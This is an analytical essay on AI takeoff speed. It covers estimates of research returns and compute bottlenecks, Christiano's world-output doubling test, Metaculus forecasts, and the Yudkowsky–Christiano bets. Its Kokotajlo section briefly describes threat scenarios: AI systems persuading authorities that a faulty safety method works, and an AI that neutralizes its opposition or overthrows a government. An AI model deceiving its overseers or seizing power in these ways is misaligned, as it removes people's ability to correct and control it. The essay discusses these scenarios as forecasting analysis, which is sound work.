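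For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had just one output figure each, an average doubling time over several years. They measured input by counting how many people published papers on the subject, and used Bayesian statistics to get a range for r:

| Software | Period | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
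| Learning by trial and error (reinforcement learning) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Logic-problem solvers (SAT) | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Only the interval for logic-problem solvers lies entirely above 1. A single observation greatly narrows the range of 0.03 to 37 that the starting assumptions allowed, but it can't show whether the model is right. It is also unclear whom to count as a researcher. The number of specialists in a new field may grow quickly while the wider profession grows slowly, and the choice of group changes r.

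The problem is worse for the economy as a whole. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed data on American productivity and the number of American researchers from 1948 to 2014. The two series rise so closely together that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 67 years of data are about as informative as three independent years would be. The data couldn't even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers made no difference.

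Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it in steps to suit a future in which AI does the research:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable, which is worth about as much again | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, add more | 4 |
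| Computing power for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, for which nobody has yet looked for the easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

They allow for a factor of three either side of 1.2, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60%.

Each adjustment is at least as large as the gap between the final estimate and the threshold. Davidson and Houlden chose to multiply by 2 for the extra capability. Small machine-learning experiments suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. With the other steps unchanged, 1.7 gives a final estimate of about 1.0, and 2.5 gives about 1.5. The estimate depends on several judgments, but they are carefully recorded, so someone who disagrees can at least point to the line in the table they would change.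 This is close to what Yudkowsky asked for in 2013.

### Whether research would run out of computing power

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. A software intelligence explosion would multiply the researchers and leave the number of computers roughly as it was, so the outcome depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If K is the computing power available for research, L the research labour and γ the weight of computing power, then total research effort is

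$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

(At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).) Suppose that γ is one half and computing power stays fixed while the number of researchers multiplies:

| σ | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Effort with a million times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
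| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

When σ is below 1, adding researchers can raise research effort only up to a limit, called the *compute bottleneck*. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the condition for an explosion in each case. If σ is above 1, λ/β must exceed 1, which is the familiar condition. If σ equals 1, λ/β must exceed 1 after being multiplied by γ, the researchers' share, so with γ at one half, a λ/β of 1.2 gives only 0.6. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find over time. With a negative β, however, even a fixed team of human researchers would cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

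One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should respond by buying far more computing power per employee. The companies did so, and the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which implies that there is no bottleneck by this measure.

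But as AI models grow, so do the experiments needed to improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that accounts for how many near-frontier experiments, close in size to its largest models, a company can afford. Although each unit of computing power got cheaper, the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

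We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. That estimate is also hard to reconcile with the companies' hiring. If additional researchers were useless without more experiments, a company whose number of experiments stayed constant would have had little reason to hire so many people. A σ between 0 and 1 would explain the hiring better, but progress would still eventually hit a ceiling.

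Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is 1, and their r of 1.2 already includes the effect of fixed computing power, so it isn't directly comparable with the chess figure of 0.83. They also draw a more hopeful conclusion from the rising size of experiments. If the most important experiments are those at the frontier, and companies haven't been able to run more of them each year, then past progress didn't depend on running more. Holding computing power fixed would then reduce r less than it seems to, so they lower it only from 4 to 3 at that step.

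*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) concludes that the existing evidence rests on weak data and badly specified models. Ho and Whitfill think it hints at r above 1 but leaves great uncertainty, and that targeted experiments are the best way forward. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible experiment in which an AI company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compares their progress. This would be expensive, but AI agents could replace some of the human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

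One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article doubted that this was the right approach and would rather study the obstacles to automating research, such as how much data AI systems need and whether they can keep learning on the job. An experiment on σ would show how well labour replaces computing power, but not when AI will be able to supply the labour.

### Estimates from 2026

The derivation of r assumes that AI already does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would sustain its own acceleration now, while people still do much of the work. Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1: the return to research, the response of AI capability to better algorithms, and the response of research effort to AI capability.

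The estimated return to research, which corresponds to r, is about 1. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year and that research input has grown at about the same rate. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts the results of many AI tests on one scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds an estimated 4.5 points to the index. To keep progress from slowing, research effort must also double over those 4.5 points, which is roughly 15% more effort per point.

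The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no convincing evidence that AI made engineers faster. Its staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and its 2026 model Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but is getting stronger.

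This conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate by Ho that efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. With research input still tripling, that would put the return to research at 2.1 and the product at about 1.2, above the threshold. Another estimate on their list, for small models, is only 1.5-fold a year, which would put the return at 0.4.

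In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to how the standard model counts researchers. The model treats software as a quantity of labour, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides progress into efficiency and capability. *Efficiency* is how much research work AI does with a given amount of computing power, on tasks it can already do. *Capability* is the share of research tasks it can do. Each has its own r, and an explosion needs both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks without increasing the supply of AI labour.

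Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, by dividing a weighted average of four estimates of how fast AI gets more efficient by the growth of staff at the leading AI companies. The capability returns, which are based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete, are much higher at 3.45, with a wider interval of 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli cautions that the ranges reflect only the spread of the published evidence, so this percentage isn't the probability of an explosion.

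Other published estimates fall on both sides of Tadepalli's. For language models, Ho and Whitfill get 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. The earlier Forethought paper by Eth and Davidson gives a range of 1 to 4, and the chess estimate remains the lowest. The four efficiency estimates that Tadepalli averages differ even more. The fastest is a 3.2-fold gain per year, based on the falling price of using AI models. The slowest is about 9% a year and counts only improvements that help small models as much as large ones. Tadepalli's efficiency returns would be about 1.4 using only the fastest estimate and 0.1 using only the slowest.

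The choice of denominator matters just as much. Staff at the leading companies more than doubled each year, but research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing by the sector's growth would put the efficiency returns at about 4.4. Erdil and colleagues described this difficulty in 2024, and newer data haven't removed it. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

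### What people could agree on r and still dispute

A reliable estimate of r would settle whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI does its own research. This makes r a crux for anyone who doubts a fast takeoff mainly because they expect good ideas to run out. But two people who agree that r is 1.2 can still expect very different takeoffs.

They may disagree about how fast software is improving when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate that software progress would immediately become 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They assume software had been doubling about every three months, so at the median it would then double about every eleven days. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, a thousandfold improvement would take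 under three months rather than 22.

This first jump can matter more than r. Davidson and Houlden assume that about half of recent AI progress came from software and the rest from more computing power. If software progress stayed at eight times its recent speed for a year, that year would contain four years' worth of AI progress at the recent overall rate. Their full model gives a probability of about 60% that three or more years' worth of progress happen within one year, and about 20% that ten or more do.

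The simple equation also sets no limit on how much software can improve, but there must be one, because no program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Davidson and Houlden guess that, when AI takes over the research, software will still have room to become between 10^6 and 10^16 times as efficient. They base this on a comparison between AI training and human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes an estimated 10^24 computing operations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to replace human researchers takes 10^28. They argue that human learning could itself be much more efficient, partly because people don't live long enough to take in all the information their brains could use. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

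In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 when software is a sixth of the way to the limit, counted in doublings. If software has room to improve ten-billion-fold, acceleration would end after a gain of about fiftyfold, although progress would remain fast for a good while afterward. Someone who thinks the limit is much further away will expect a far larger explosion from the same starting r.

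Estimates of r also come from past trends, so they reveal little about methods that nobody has discovered yet. Davidson and Houlden leave out the possibility that AI smarter than people finds a radically new way to make progress, or that present methods stop working. They say their model therefore understates the chance of extreme outcomes in both directions. Yudkowsky gives undiscovered methods far more weight. He argues that a smarter mind will search out whatever unusually good opportunities exist and ignore the bad ones, so what we don't know should raise our estimate of what it can achieve.

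Another limit on what r can show is that AI research may speed up without the rest of the world doing so. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that make AI useful across the economy. Computers can check many improvements to algorithms, which makes such work easier for AI to master than most jobs. Even within AI research, acceleration may come in spurts. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum speed, AI can at most double that speed, and further progress has to come from parts of the work at which AI may be worse.

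To answer "Is r above 1?", Howard's clairvoyant would first need to know who counts as a researcher and what counts as a doubling of software that becomes more capable as well as cheaper to run. An easier question to resolve is how much the computing power needed to reach a given score on a fixed test falls each year, excluding the effect of better chips. If the companies also published the size of their research staff and their spending on experiments, forecasters could track the ratio from year to year. The ratio would still describe research by people with some help from AI, and its value might change once AI did all the work.

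Even a definite answer on whether r is above 1 wouldn't decide between Yudkowsky and Christiano. An r above 1 produces the kind of acceleration Christiano expects, in which each doubling is shorter than the last. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how long the first doublings would take.

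## World output doubling in four years before it doubles in one

In 2018, Christiano proposed measuring takeoff by the output of the whole world economy, or gross world product (GWP). He called takeoff slow if output doubles over some full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. He expected a slow takeoff, and thought an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year one.

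An economy that doubles in n years at a steady pace grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. This is 9% a year for an eight-year doubling, 19% for four years, 41% for two and 100% for one. At the recent growth rate of about 3%, world output takes about 23 years to double. A slow takeoff requires the economy to average about six times its present growth rate for four years before it starts doubling within a year.

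Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military advantages. He expects people to build AI that can raise growth to about 50% before they build AI that can double output in a year, probably years before. If so, the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that was already changing very fast, and governments would have had plenty of warning.

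### Before the start or before the end

The test has an ambiguity that is easy to miss. "Before the first one-year doubling" could mean before that year starts or before it ends. Suppose that an AI sector makes up 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 3%. If total output is 1 in year 0, then in year t it is

$$Y(t) = 0.01\cdot 10^{t} + 0.99\cdot 1.03^{t}$$

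Assume that both parts were already growing at these rates before year 0. The first one-year doubling starts at the time s when output a year later will be exactly twice as high, so Y(s+1) = 2Y(s). Writing this out and collecting terms gives

$$0.08\cdot 10^{s} = 0.9603\cdot 1.03^{s}, \qquad s = \frac{\ln(0.9603/0.08)}{\ln(10/1.03)} \approx 1.09$$

The one-year doubling therefore runs from year 1.09 to year 2.09. The first four-year doubling is complete at the time t when output is twice what it was four years earlier, so Y(t) = 2Y(t−4). This gives

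$$0.009998\cdot 10^{t} = 0.7692\cdot 1.03^{t}, \qquad t = \frac{\ln(0.7692/0.009998)}{\ln(10/1.03)} \approx 1.91$$

The four-year doubling ends about ten months after the one-year doubling starts and two months before the one-year doubling ends. Takeoff therefore counts as fast if "before" means before the one-year doubling starts, and slow if it means before the one-year doubling ends.

The second reading makes the test almost impossible to fail. Suppose that the first one-year doubling ends today. Output was half its present level a year ago and, if the economy had been growing, less than half four years ago. It has therefore more than doubled over four years, so the first four-year doubling must already be complete. The only exception is an economy that was no larger a year ago than it had been three years before that. The start of the one-year doubling is the more useful cutoff because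 it lets the growth rate of the AI sector affect the answer:

| AI sector's yearly growth | First four-year doubling complete | First one-year doubling starts | First one-year doubling ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | year 4.09 | year 4.27 | year 5.27 |
| 5-fold | year 2.75 | year 2.19 | year 3.19 |
| 10-fold | year 1.91 | year 1.09 | year 2.09 |
| 100-fold | year 0.95 | year 0.00 | year 1.00 |

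*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* puts the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff at about threefold annual growth in the AI sector. The line rises to about 3.2-fold if the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year. The AI sector's initial share of 1% affects when the doublings happen, but not whether the four-year doubling comes first.

Official figures also may not show which doubling came first, because statisticians usually publish world output as one total per calendar year. In the tenfold example, the second year's total is only about 1.6 times the total four years earlier. The third year's total is 3.5 times the second year's and more than five times the total four years earlier, so both doublings would first appear in the same annual figure.

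### The forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people submit probability forecasts. Its version of the test, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2018), keeps Christiano's wording almost unchanged in its full title, including the ambiguous "before". It opened in March 2018, closes to new forecasts in 2030 and is due to resolve in 2050. In April 2025, 221 forecasters collectively gave a 57% chance of "yes", with a range of 40% to 65%. The forecast was still 57% that October, with one more forecaster.

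This 57% is hard to interpret. On the same site, WilliamKiely (2020) asks in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* whether any four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. A four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens, so with the same deadline the 57% should be no higher than the 43%. The two groups of forecasters may disagree, or those answering the first question may have assumed that output would double in a year at some point and considered only whether a four-year doubling would come before that.

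The title also doesn't specify how the question resolves if neither doubling occurs by 2050. If it resolves "no", a sceptic who expects AI to change little would make the same forecast as someone who expects a very fast takeoff in 2051.

A later question, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), removes the ambiguity by asking which doubling finishes first, but under that reading the slower doubling almost always does. The forecast of 61%, from 45 people, may therefore mostly reflect whether they expect world output ever to double within eight years.

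### Whether history has skipped a step

Christiano's rule can also be applied to the past, since it compares any doubling with one that takes four times as long. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts used estimates of world output going back more than 10,000 years. It looked for times when output doubled in n years but had never doubled in 4n years or less before that doubling began.

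AI Impacts found two apparent cases in which world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years. Farming began during this earlier period, around 9000 BC. Records from before 10,000 BC are so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate. At the rate of growth just before that date, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

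The figures came from Wikipedia, which took most of them from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. Estimates for periods this long ago are rough, and a modest error in the figure for 4000 BC could create or remove an exception to Christiano's rule. But if the figures are about right, farming arrived faster than the rule allows and the Industrial Revolution didn't. A fast takeoff by this test would be unusual, but someone who expects AI to change the economy as much as farming or the Industrial Revolution did has one precedent for it and one against.

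### Ordinary growth until the end

Yudkowsky objected to the test in his 2021 dialogue with Christiano. He expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling if an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as a one-year doubling.

The two men therefore disagree about the test, but it could never resolve in Yudkowsky's favour while anyone was around to notice. Ordinary growth in the meantime can't help to decide between them. Yudkowsky expects it right up to the end, and Christiano expects it until takeoff begins, so another year of 3% growth has a Bayes factor close to 1. A four-year doubling would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky, but nobody could observe the result that would confirm his view. (They discussed bets on growth in 2021 as well, but the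 bet they made was about a mathematics contest.)

Yudkowsky's main reason is that law and bureaucracy, not technology, hold back most of the economy. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes on bureaucracy. If the law forbids people to build more houses, it will forbid AIs to build them too. He expects such barriers to hold until an AI is powerful enough to get around them, at which point growth figures will no longer matter. Christiano replies that deployment will also speed up in stages. Today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick, so the AI in between should take an intermediate time.

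Regulation could distort the test in either direction. Delaying every use of AI by five years wouldn't change the result, because both doublings would happen five years later. But if regulation holds back several generations of AI and is then lifted all at once, gradual progress in the laboratory becomes a sudden jump in output. And if firms and regulators let AI into one industry at a time, a sudden jump in capabilities could look like a slow takeoff.

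### The point of no return

Kokotajlo (2020), who had worked on the historical check for AI Impacts, raises another objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argues that what matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two may require different AI abilities and take different amounts of time. Anyone who uses growth as an indicator of the point of no return has to show that the two will come at about the same time.

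Kokotajlo gives several reasons why growth might come later. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but could still be worth the money to a political faction that wants power. Designing new products, building factories for them and displacing established firms may take years, while a political or military takeover may not. Even without seizing power, AI systems might become impossible to stop if they could persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method worked.

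He also offers the historical example of European powers, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its ancient trend, and its growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one reader compressed the timescale to match the modern economy. American output would double in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then in seven, and observers would suspect a new kind of growth only at the end of the second doubling. Kokotajlo answered that he had chosen 1700 because growth first seemed to be taking off then, and that the point of no return had already passed by that time.

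Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which the test result doesn't match the danger. In one, companies take years to deploy AI widely, but people see the progress and the early accidents, and many groups have comparable systems. This is a slow takeoff in every sense he cares about, yet growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year because research speeds up before the earlier inventions have spread. In the other, a government gathers the country's computing power and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly neutralizes its opposition, but it is so expensive to run that the economy still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

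In a discussion of the 2021 dialogue, Kokotajlo gave a 70% chance of fast takeoff in the intuitive sense, but about 85% by Christiano's definition.

Christiano wasn't persuaded. According to Kokotajlo, he still expected growth to speed up first, because companies would develop AI products much faster than past products. They could deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Christiano's more recent forecasts make this argument harder to rely on. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (November 2026), he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

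In that case, output would give little warning. A four-year doubling that finished in November 2027 would have started in November 2023. Three years of 3% growth raise output by about 9%, so output would have to grow another 83% in the final year to double. If it didn't, the superintelligence would arrive before any four-year doubling was complete, and so without that warning. Takeoff could still count as slow by Christiano's test, since output might take several more years to double within a year.

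### What output figures leave out

Even with careful resolution criteria, "world output" isn't a simple quantity. The economist Phil Trammell told Epoch AI in an interview that "real GDP is not a quantity." Statisticians can't add haircuts to computer chips directly, so they weight them by price, and the weights matter a great deal when some prices collapse.

Suppose a basket of goods costs $100, with half spent on things AI can make and half on things it can't. AI makes the first half ten times cheaper and the second half 10% cheaper. The basket now costs $50, so the same income buys twice as much. If the first half became 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket would cost about $45 and the same income would buy 2.2 times as much, only about 11% more than with the tenfold drop. Statisticians can update the weights every year, but this helps only if people keep spending a large share of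 their money on the goods that became cheap. The objection is weaker if AI can also run robots well enough to make nearly everything cheaper.

The economists Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026) they explain why output may not follow. They think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. Standard growth theory allows much faster growth, but only under several assumptions that they doubt will all hold. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on what AI produces. Firms would need buyers for the extra output and reasons to invest in producing it. The economy would have to avoid AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy much of its value, and automated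 research would have to make technology advance explosively.

Moll and Imas advise thinking about how rich people will be rather than about growth rates. Growth of 4.7% a year makes a country twice as rich after 15 years. The 19% growth in Christiano's test would make it 13 times as rich if it lasted that long. His test requires only four years of such growth, but even that is far more than Moll and Imas expect. If they are right, AI could become superhuman at research decades before world output doubles in either four years or one.

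### AI's effect on growth so far

AI has begun to affect output, mainly through the money that companies spend on data centers. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that this spending had raised American GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Furman calculated how far the spending had risen above its 2015–2022 trend, a gap that had reached 1.3% of GDP, and used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the economy with and without this extra spending. The effect is small because companies imported about three-quarters of what they bought, and imports don't count towards American GDP. When he included the rise in share prices that came with the boom, the effect was about 0.6%.

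These figures are for the level of GDP, and the boom began in mid-2024. They amount to 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. For world output to double in four years, annual growth would have to be about 16 percentage points higher than it is now.

A test of world output should count the imports, though, because a chip that an American company buys from abroad is part of another country's output. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so its extra spending is roughly 0.3% of the world total, before subtracting any other spending it displaces.

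A building boom can't produce a takeoff by itself either. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) expects investment in American data centers to average 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway boom reached. But even if all of this were new American output, going from nothing to 3.6% would raise GDP by about 3.6% once, and holding investment at that share wouldn't add another 3.6% every year.

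Lasting acceleration would have to come from productivity, which Furman's estimate leaves out. He calls the signs of an AI effect on productivity "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds that the effect on productivity growth appears small so far. It attributes the recent rise in American productivity growth mostly to causes that predate generative AI. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more optimistic argument, that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies had started to benefit from earlier investment in AI. The two accounts give different causes for the rise, and a rise in total productivity can't show which is right.

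A small effect now is also weak evidence of how fast a later takeoff will be. In the example with the tenfold AI sector, total growth over the year before year 0 is only 3.9%, and the first one-year doubling starts 13 months later.

### Other measures

An alternative is to measure growth in a leading country, where the effects may appear sooner and the statistics are better. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which Moll and others agreed in August, is on whether American real GDP per person will rise by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on "yes" against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, a bettor breaks even on average if the chance of "yes" is 20%.

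The terms settle most of the details that Christiano's one sentence left open. They name the official data series and specify which revision decides a close call. Only humans count as people, even if the official statistics someday include AIs. Output must be 15% above any level it had reached up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count by itself. If output fell by 15% and then recovered fully within a year, it would grow by almost 18% during the recovery without passing its old peak.

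The bet is much easier to resolve than Christiano's test, but it measures when explosive growth arrives rather than how suddenly. Growth would pass 15% in either a slow or a fast takeoff. Moll's side wins if AI disappoints or adoption takes decades. Someone with Yudkowsky's views would also bet on that side, since he expects ordinary growth until the world ends.

A lower threshold has the same weakness. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes a debate about when American growth will first exceed 5%, for which Ege Erdil then gave a median of 2055 to 2060. Measuring the speed of takeoff requires a question about the time between two events. One such question, on the page of Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), asks how many years will separate the development of human-level AI from the first time world output is 25% higher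 than in any previous year. The median is 3.4 years, and the range runs from 1.6 years *before* human-level AI to 13.7 years after it. The low end fits Christiano's expectation that growth comes first. People would still have to agree on when AI had reached human level.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suggests measuring progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robotics. The measure is how many years of progress, at the pace of the past two decades, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI could do all their intellectual work. This is closer than GDP to what most people fear or hope for, and it avoids many of the price-index problems. But someone would have to define a year of progress in robotics.

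Kokotajlo's definition is the furthest from economic statistics. He would call a takeoff slower the more the period before the point of no return is marked by five things: smaller failures that people can learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread concern about the risk, several leading projects rather than one, and a world that is already changing in strange ways. He admits that this definition isn't precise enough to resolve a forecast, but says he would rather work on making the right definition precise than adopt a precise one that misses the point.

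AI companies' revenue is easier to observe. Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that build AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. In the two-sector example, the AI sector's growth rate determines whether the four-year doubling comes first, with the dividing line at about 3.2-fold a year. Forecasters could therefore predict how much AI revenue will grow in the year after it first passes 5% of world output. In the example, that forecast could be checked about 18 months before the first four-year doubling was complete if the AI sector tripled every year, two months before if it grew tenfold, and five months after if it grew hundredfold.

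The resolution criteria for a question about AI revenue would have to exclude sales from one AI company to another, or the same dollar could count several times. If prices fell, revenue could also grow little while AI did much more work. And if a company or government kept its best AI to itself, revenue would not reflect that AI's abilities, because its owner would not be selling it.

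## The Yudkowsky–Christiano bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

The only bet Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on after their 2021 dialogues was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Two companies' AIs reached it in July 2025. The bet's relevance to takeoff is less clear, because the two men chose this question only after many that were more relevant had failed to produce a bet.

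### The search for a disagreement

Christiano wanted bets because of an argument about track records. Yudkowsky had written that events kept surprising people who reasoned as Christiano did. His favourite example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Christiano thought this was nonsense. He offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named, and said he would mostly predict by extending existing trends.

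Yudkowsky recalled that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee, but a reader later checked two forecasting sites and found forecasts of about 65% on both just before the match. AlphaGo still arrived well ahead of the older trend, since Bostrom had written in 2014 that Go programs might need another decade at their usual rate of progress.

Economic growth was an obvious candidate. Christiano thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before an AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to reach. Their probabilities finally differed, but, as with the four-year doubling test, Yudkowsky couldn't win until the world was ending. Christiano tried to fix this in the comments on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, and proposed to pay Yudkowsky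 as soon as the end seemed too near for four such years to happen first, for example if growth went from below 10% one year to 50% the next. Christiano found this unsatisfying because the conditions were rather arbitrary and the payment would come right before the end.

They also considered the revenue of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, released that summer. Christiano expected it to earn less than $10 million a year at first and then to double its income every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if programmers everywhere were using it within two. He offered to bet on "literally anything else" against Christiano's curve. But Christiano was claiming only that Codex's value wouldn't jump, not that it would succeed. When they tried to define a jump in income, they found that income was a bad measure of sudden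 progress, because programmers would take time to adopt even an AI whose abilities had leapt ahead, and competition might keep a company's earnings low however useful its product became.

Christiano's forecast about Nvidia was much easier to check. He thought the company sold its AI chips for about ten times what they cost to make, that competitors would erode this margin, and that its shares would therefore do worse than those of other AI companies. Yudkowsky had no opinion about Nvidia that differed from the market's. Christiano could have bet against other investors, but he wouldn't have learned anything about Yudkowsky's view of takeoff from the result.

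The size of training runs looked more promising as the subject of a bet. Yudkowsky said that if one AI project cost more than $50 billion, the world would begin to look a little more like Christiano's than his own. He guessed that spending of $10 trillion was about twenty times more probable on Christiano's view. But Christiano hadn't said when this would happen. If the money was never spent, he could always answer that it was still too early, so Yudkowsky could lose the bet but not win it. Yudkowsky had also misunderstood the $10 trillion figure, which was Christiano's estimate for the whole effort, including chip factories and data centers. Christiano later said that he didn't expect anyone to spend that much on a single model until after people had faced the main danger from AI.

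Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the discussion, suggested using a basket of AI tests. Yudkowsky and Christiano could extend the trend relating scores to model size, then count how many scores rose above it within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted that they could agree on terms. He would look at the same trend lines as Christiano before naming any probability. He did predict that AI would pass through the human range of ability faster with each successive skill. But he thought that if the data showed this speedup, Christiano would extend that trend and make the same forecast.

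They came closest to their real disagreement when they discussed inventions. Christiano said that in a crowded field he would soon be very surprised by any clever idea worth as much as a fourfold increase in computing power. Yudkowsky expected more large gains than that. They checked the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. By Christiano's reading, the transformer had cut the computing power needed for English–German translation about a hundredfold, and for English–French about tenfold. He admitted that this surprised him and counted against his view, although he expected such gains to shrink as more people worked on a problem. He said it would be significant further evidence against his view if DeepMind beat Google's own researchers at translation by a factor of ten the following year. To bet on this, they would have had to agree on which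 fields were crowded, and companies would have had to publish how much computing power their most expensive models used, which Yudkowsky doubted any company would do.

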